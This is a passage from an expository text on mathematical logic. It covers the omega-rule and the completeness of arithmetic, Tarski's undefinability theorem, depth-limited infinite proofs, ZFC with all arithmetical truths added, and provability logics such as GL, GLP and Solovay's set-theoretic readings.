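- If the prover can settle B and C, it can also settle "not B" and "B and C".
- Suppose it can settle each of B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. If it proves all of them, the omega-rule gives "for every x, B(x)". Otherwise it refutes some B(n), and this counterexample refutes the general claim.

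"There is an x such that B(x)" means "not every x satisfies ¬B(x)", so these steps cover all sentences. The prover therefore proves either A or ¬A for each sentence A, and since it proves only truths, it proves whichever one is true.

The argument never uses PA's induction axioms, so it also works for Robinson's arithmetic Q. The omega-rule makes induction unnecessary. If A(0) holds and A(n) always implies A(n+1), ordinary logic gives A(1), then A(2), and so on, and the omega-rule concludes that A(n) holds for every n.

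Ordinals measure the length of an infinite proof. A proof of a true Pi-1 sentence goes through the cases one after another and then draws the conclusion, which takes ω + 1 lines. A true Pi-3 sentence may need infinitely many proofs of roughly that length, followed by a conclusion, which takes ω² + 1 lines. Each further pair of quantifiers raises the exponent by one, so every arithmetical truth has a proof shorter than ω^ω. Feferman's route to arithmetical truth, which imitates the omega-rule, needs reflection up to the same ordinals.

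The rule also excludes the complete but unsound theories that a reasoner can reach by changing its mind, because these theories are omega-inconsistent and adding the rule would make them inconsistent. Salehi and Seraji cite a theorem that true arithmetic is the only extension of Q that is both complete and omega-consistent.

### Can a proof have infinitely many premises?

A proof should let a doubter check a claim in finitely many steps, and nobody can check infinitely many premises. The *Carnap rule* entry therefore says that the rule has no place in formal theories in Hilbert's sense. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Infinite induction* entry calls systems that contain it "semi-formal". One could also object that the rule only restates what it means for a general claim to be true. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture that went through the even numbers one by one would not show why the conjecture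 holds.

One reply is to replace the infinitely many premises with a program. The constructive omega-rule allows inferring "for every x, A(x)" only if some program produces a proof of A(n) for each n. The whole infinite proof then has a finite description. According to a comment on *The Completeness of PA with the ω-rule*, Joseph Shoenfield showed that this restricted rule still proves every arithmetical truth. The comment also cites a proof by Franzén that needs only very simple programs.

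The earlier argument doesn't establish this stronger result. A proof of a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for all z, R(x, y, z)" seems to need a suitable y for each x, but there may be no program that computes such a y from x.

A proof can avoid choosing between alternatives if each line is a list of sentences, with the claim that at least one of them is true. We first rewrite the sentence we want to prove so that "not" applies only to equations, then work backwards from a list containing only that sentence. If a list contains "there is a y such that B(y)", we add B(0), later B(1), and so on, without removing anything. If it contains "for every z, C(z)", we split the construction into infinitely many branches, one for each of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. If it contains "B and C", we split it into two branches, one for B and one for C. If it contains "B or C",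 we add both B and C to the list. A branch ends when its list includes a true equation or a true negated equation.

If some branch went on for ever, every sentence on it would be false, including the original sentence at the start. So if the original sentence is true, every branch ends, and reading the tree from its ends back to its start gives a proof. A program can construct this tree without determining which y is suitable.

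This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the program also constructs a tree for every false sentence. To know that a tree is a proof, we have to know that all its branches end, and for the trees just described this is exactly as hard as knowing that the sentence is true. As with names for ordinals, we need independent grounds for accepting the finite description as correct.

The objection is therefore right about people and ordinary computers, which can't learn arithmetical truths this way. But it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the set of sentences the rule generates. An idealised reasoner is identified with such a set, and an infinite-time machine could go through the premises of these proofs. Finite mathematicians also use infinite proofs to study PA. Following Kurt Schütte, proof theorists replace uses of induction in PA's proofs with uses of the omega-rule, then measure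 PA's strength by the ordinals that the resulting infinite proofs require.

### Tarski's theorem

PA with the omega-rule is sound and complete and can code its own syntax, so by the four-way theorem it has no theoremhood predicate in its own language. This also follows directly from Tarski's theorem, because the prover proves exactly the truths of arithmetic, and a predicate for "I prove x" would therefore also be a predicate for "x is true".

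Suppose some formula Tr(x) of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "Tr does not hold of the code of L". If L is true, then Tr doesn't hold of its code, so L isn't true. If L is false, then Tr holds of its code, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such formula.

L would be an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* contrasts it with Gödel's sentence G. G must exist, because PA's theoremhood predicate exists and the diagonal lemma produces G from it. L would exist only if Tr did, so we can escape the paradox by concluding that neither L nor Tr exists.

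The textbook also proves a more general version of the theorem. If a consistent theory can compute substitutions, as Q can, then there is no formula P(x) for which the theory proves P of the code of each of its theorems and refutes P of the code of each non-theorem. PA can have a predicate that is true of exactly its theorems because it leaves many sentences about that predicate undecided. Since true arithmetic proves every true arithmetical sentence and refutes every false one, a predicate true of exactly its theorems would be a formula of the kind the theorem rules out.

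### What true arithmetic can still describe

True arithmetic can still code sentences without the predicate. The number 2430 still codes "0 = 0", and true arithmetic can define which numbers code sentences, what substitution does, and which numbers code proofs in PA. It proves every truth about PA's theorems, including that PA is consistent and that PA can't prove its own consistency. It settles whether any given program halts and whether set theory proves any given sentence. It can describe every prover whose theorems have an arithmetical definition, however high in the arithmetical hierarchy, but its own theorems have no such definition.

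A prover of all arithmetical truths can describe its own theorems one at a time. Since it proves A exactly when A is true, the sentence A can serve as a translation of "I prove A". On this translation, its factivity becomes "if A, then A" and its consistency becomes "0 does not equal 1", both of which are trivial. As with the operator K in epistemic arithmetic, the translation works only when A is written out in full. It can't express "there is a sentence that I don't prove", which needs a predicate that applies to codes of sentences.

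True arithmetic also contains general claims about its own theorems up to any fixed level of the hierarchy, stated with the truth definition for that level. For example, let Tr₅ be the formula that defines truth for Sigma-5 sentences. Applying the diagonal lemma to its negation gives a sentence D equivalent to "D is not a true Sigma-5 sentence". If D were a Sigma-5 sentence, it would be a liar sentence, true exactly when it is not true. So D is not a Sigma-5 sentence, and is therefore true. A reasoner can have such a predicate for every level, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot combine them all into one.

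### Limited uses of the rule

If we limit how a prover may use the omega-rule, it again has a theoremhood predicate. *The omega-rule interpretation of transfinite provability logic* (Fernández-Duque and Joosten, 2017) ranks infinite proofs by how deeply they nest the rule. Its base theories are stronger than PA, but the idea is the same for PA. A proof of depth 0 is an ordinary proof. A sentence A has a proof of depth 1 if there is a formula B(x) such that PA proves each of B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, and also proves "if every x satisfies B(x), then A". At depth 2, the proofs of the individual cases may themselves have depth 1.

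Boolos is credited with observing that the number of uses of the rule matters less than how deeply they are nested. Suppose one use gives "for every x, B(x)", and PA can then derive each of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on from this, so that a second use gives "for every x, C(x)". A single use would have been enough, applied to the formula "B(x), and if every number satisfies B, then C(x)". PA proves each case, and the general claim implies both results. A deeper proof can do more because each of its infinitely many premises may depend on a different use of the rule.

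The definition of depth 1 has the form "there is a B such that for every n there is a proof of B(n)", with PA's proof of A from the general claim added to the first part. It is therefore a Sigma-3 definition. Each further level of nesting adds two quantifiers:

| Depth allowed | Proves every true sentence up to | Level of its theoremhood predicate | Level at which it misses a truth |
|---|---|---|---|
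| 0 | Sigma-1 | Sigma-1 | Pi-1 |
| 1 | Sigma-3 | Sigma-3 | Pi-3 |
| 2 | Sigma-5 | Sigma-5 | Pi-5 |
| n | Sigma-(2n + 1) | Sigma-(2n + 1) | Pi-(2n + 1) |
| every finite depth | all levels | none in arithmetic | none |

The last column follows from Salehi and Seraji's generalisation of Gödel's theorem. The second and third columns show why Gödel's second theorem also holds at each finite depth. If a prover of depth n proves A, then "I prove A" is a true Sigma-(2n + 1) sentence, so the prover can prove that too. This is derivability condition D1, and the other two conditions also hold. Therefore no prover of fixed depth can prove its own consistency, although a prover one level deeper can. Every arithmetical truth has a proof of some finite depth, so provability stops being definable in arithmetic only when we combine all the finite depths.

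Rosser proved his theorems in 1937 for much stronger systems, which add Peano's axioms to *Principia Mathematica*. He considered systems that allow one use of the rule, two uses, ω uses, ω + 1 uses and so on, as well as the system with unlimited uses. Under suitable assumptions about consistency, each of these systems leaves some sentence undecided and can't prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. Rosser also found that the system with ω uses isn't closed under the rule, because the proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on may together take up all ω uses, leaving none to derive the conclusion.

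With unlimited uses of the omega-rule, PA is complete but *Principia* is not, because *Principia* can also express claims about sets of numbers. In its language, "A is provable with the omega-rule" means "A belongs to every set of sentences that contains the axioms and is closed under the rules", so the prover regains a theoremhood predicate. The omega-rule covers only claims about all numbers, so it does not give the prover a similar way to settle claims about all sets.

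Tarski remarked in 1939 that he had stated in earlier papers that such systems contain undecidable sentences, and that logicians, including Rosser, seemed to have missed this. He also gave a general theorem: if a set of true statements is definable within a system, that set leaves some statement of the system undecided. This theorem is very close to the four-way theorem that McCullough proved in 1995.

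### Set theory with every arithmetical truth added

McCullough's ZFC+ consists of the usual axioms of set theory and all true sentences of arithmetic. It settles every arithmetical question, and does so correctly if its other axioms are sound. But the predicate is available again, this time because the language of ZFC+ can define arithmetical truth.

The definition considers ways of labelling each arithmetical sentence "true" or "false". A labelling is correct if it meets these conditions:

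- It gives each equation between particular numbers the label that calculation gives.
- It labels "not A" true exactly when it labels A false.
- It labels "A and B" true exactly when it labels both A and B true.
- It labels "for every x, A(x)" true exactly when it labels all of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on true.

Only one labelling meets all the conditions, and a sentence is true if that labelling marks it true. The labelling is an infinite set, so set theory can refer to it. Arithmetic can refer only to individual numbers, which can code finite parts of the labelling but not all of it.

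We can now define the theorems of ZFC+. A proof uses only finitely many arithmetical axioms, and joining them with "and" gives a single true sentence. So S is a theorem of ZFC+ exactly when ordinary set theory proves "if A, then S" for some true sentence A of arithmetic. The diagonal lemma then produces a Gödel sentence for ZFC+, which is true but unprovable if ZFC+ is sound.

This Gödel sentence can't be equivalent in ZFC+ to any sentence of arithmetic, because ZFC+ decides all of those. The continuum hypothesis is a less artificial example of a sentence that ZFC+ leaves undecided. The hypothesis is that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. The usual methods for showing that set theory can't decide it don't change any arithmetical truths, so they also work for ZFC+.

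McCullough adds that ZFC+ can't prove its own consistency. Gödel's proof applies because ZFC+ meets all three derivability conditions. For the first, D1, suppose ZFC+ proves S with the help of a true arithmetical sentence A. Then it has A as an axiom, can prove that A is true, and can confirm that set theory proves "if A, then S". It therefore proves that S is one of its theorems. Having a theoremhood predicate wouldn't be enough by itself, since some definable theories have one and still prove their own consistency.

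If every sentence of set theory is either true or false, adding all the true ones would make the theory complete again. By the same argument as for arithmetic, no formula of set theory would then define the theory's theorems. A richer language could define them, but a sound reasoner that used that language would be incomplete.

### The logic of infinite proofs

Second-order arithmetic is a smaller step beyond PA than set theory. It adds sets of numbers, and its axioms provide a set for every property of numbers that its language can define. Enderton (2002) writes in *Omega logic references* that the omega-rule makes first-order arithmetic trivial but is useful for second-order arithmetic. Steven Orey's 1956 completeness theorem implies that second-order arithmetic with the rule proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its omega-models. The numbers in an omega-model are the ordinary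 natural numbers, but the model may contain only some of the sets of those numbers.

Suppose that "for every set X, A(X)" is true, where A quantifies only over numbers. It is also true in every omega-model, because an omega-model has the same numbers and no additional sets, so the prover proves it by Orey's theorem. The claim that a sentence is provable with the omega-rule also has this form, as it did in Rosser's systems. So whenever the prover proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, and D1 holds again.

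This parallels PA's ability to prove every true Sigma-1 sentence, and the parallel extends to deciding properties. PA can correctly settle every case of a property exactly when a program can decide that property. With the omega-rule, second-order arithmetic can do so for exactly the hyperarithmetical properties, those a program can decide with an oracle obtained by repeating the jump along a computable ordinal. Apt (1976), in *Semantics of the Infinitistic Rules of Proof*, says that work on second-order arithmetic with the omega-rule first revealed this analogy, which influenced later research.

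*Omega-consistency and the diamond* (Boolos 1980) showed that GL, the logic of ordinary provability in PA, is also the logic of provability in PA with one use of the omega-rule. Fernández-Duque and Joosten report that Boolos later obtained GL for second-order arithmetic with unlimited uses of the rule. So one can't tell from the propositional laws of a prover's own provability whether its proofs are finite.

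Differences appear when one logic describes two provers together. Let [0]A mean that second-order arithmetic proves A in the ordinary way, and let [1]A mean that it does so with the omega-rule. Each box obeys the laws of GL, and two laws connect them:

- [0]A → [1]A
- ¬[0]A → [1]¬[0]A

The first law is that the stronger prover proves everything the weaker one does. The second is that if the weaker prover doesn't prove A, the stronger one proves that it doesn't. It does this by applying the omega-rule to the separate cases, as in the proof that PA is consistent. No consistent prover that obeys GL could satisfy the second law about its own theorems, because it would then prove its own consistency. Boolos showed that the resulting logic, the two-box version of Giorgi Japaridze's GLP, captures all the propositional laws that relate these two provers. Fernández-Duque and Joosten extended this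 to a series of boxes, one for each depth of nesting below a given computable ordinal.

Such results are harder to prove for infinite proofs than for finite ones. Solovay's program for PA goes through all proofs in order, but a program can't list infinite proofs this way. *Infinitary provability logic* (2026) points out that Solovay's argument relies on the theory recognising a well-ordering of its proofs that fits its provability predicate. The paper obtains lower and upper bounds for the logic in some special cases of its more general setting.

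### Truth in every model of set theory

Solovay also studied two readings of □A that replace proof with truth in certain models of set theory. According to *Solovay's completeness without fixed points*, his 1976 paper mentioned his results on these readings only briefly. Boolos published detailed proofs in *Modal logic within set theory*, where he dates the discovery to autumn 1975.

On one reading, □A means that A is true in all transitive models of set theory. These are sets that satisfy the axioms, use the real membership relation, and contain all the members of their members. Their natural numbers are the ordinary ones, so every arithmetical truth holds in all of them. A reasoner that accepts whatever holds in all transitive models therefore accepts at least the theorems of ZFC+.

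On the other reading, □A means that A is true in every universe V_κ cut off at an inaccessible cardinal κ. In ordinary set theory, the levels V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on, familiar from Pakhomov's set theory, continue through the infinite ordinals. An inaccessible cardinal κ is an uncountable cardinal too large to be reached from smaller cardinals by the operations of set theory, and the level V_κ then satisfies all the axioms. When □A occurs inside a statement about V_κ, it refers only to the smaller universes of this kind that V_κ contains.

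On this reading, we can derive Löb's law, □(□A → A) → □A, without a self-referential sentence. Suppose A fails in some of these universes, and take the smallest one where it fails. A holds in every smaller universe, so in this one □A is true and A is false, and □A → A fails. So if □A → A holds in every universe, A does too. The analogue of Gödel's second theorem also follows from there being a smallest universe. The statement ¬□⊥ now means that at least one such universe exists. This is false in the smallest universe, which contains no others, so ¬□⊥ isn't true in all of them.

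McCallum (2002), in *The liar and the semantics of set theory (expansion)*, lists the axioms that Solovay found for this reading, on the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. They are the axioms of GL and one more:

□(□A → B) ∨ □((□B ∧ B) → A)

The extra axiom holds because any two of these universes are nested, one inside the other. Suppose both halves fail. Then there is a universe U in which □A is true and B is false, and a universe W in which □B and B are true and A is false. U and W are different, since they disagree about B. If W contains U, then B is true in U, because □B is true in W. If U contains W, then A is true in W, because □A is true in U. Both cases contradict the choice of U and W.

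The axiom fails for PA's provability. If A is ¬p and B is p, the axiom is false at world 1 of the three-world tree from the earlier discussion of GL, where p is true at only one of the two end worlds.

The same substitution also makes it fail for transitive models, if p is the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis is true in one transitive model of the smallest possible height and false in another. Because their height is the smallest possible, the two models contain the same ordinals and no transitive models of set theory. Neither therefore contains the other, and they are related like the two end worlds of the tree.

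| Meaning of □A | Arrangement of worlds in the finite Kripke models |
|---|---|
| PA proves A | a tree |
| A is true in all transitive models of set theory | layers, with arrows from each world to all worlds in later layers |
| A is true in every V_κ with κ inaccessible | a single line |

The height of a transitive model determines which sentences are true in some transitive model inside it, so transitive models fall into layers. Boolos notes that the logic for transitive models is stronger than GL, and that the logic for inaccessible cardinals is stronger still. Logics further down the table have more laws, although the condition for □A is easier to meet. Every theorem of set theory is true in all its transitive models, but so is the consistency of set theory, which is not a theorem.

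*The Logic of Correct Models* (2024) extends Solovay's approach to a series of boxes, where [n]A means that A is true in every transitive set that agrees with the whole universe about statements up to the level Sigma-(n + 1) in a hierarchy like that of arithmetic. Assuming Gödel's axiom that every set is constructible, the laws of these boxes are exactly those of GLP with an added axiom that arranges the models in a line. Each box can be defined separately in the language of set theory, but no single formula with n as a variable defines them all. Such a formula could be used to define truth for every sentence of the language, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.
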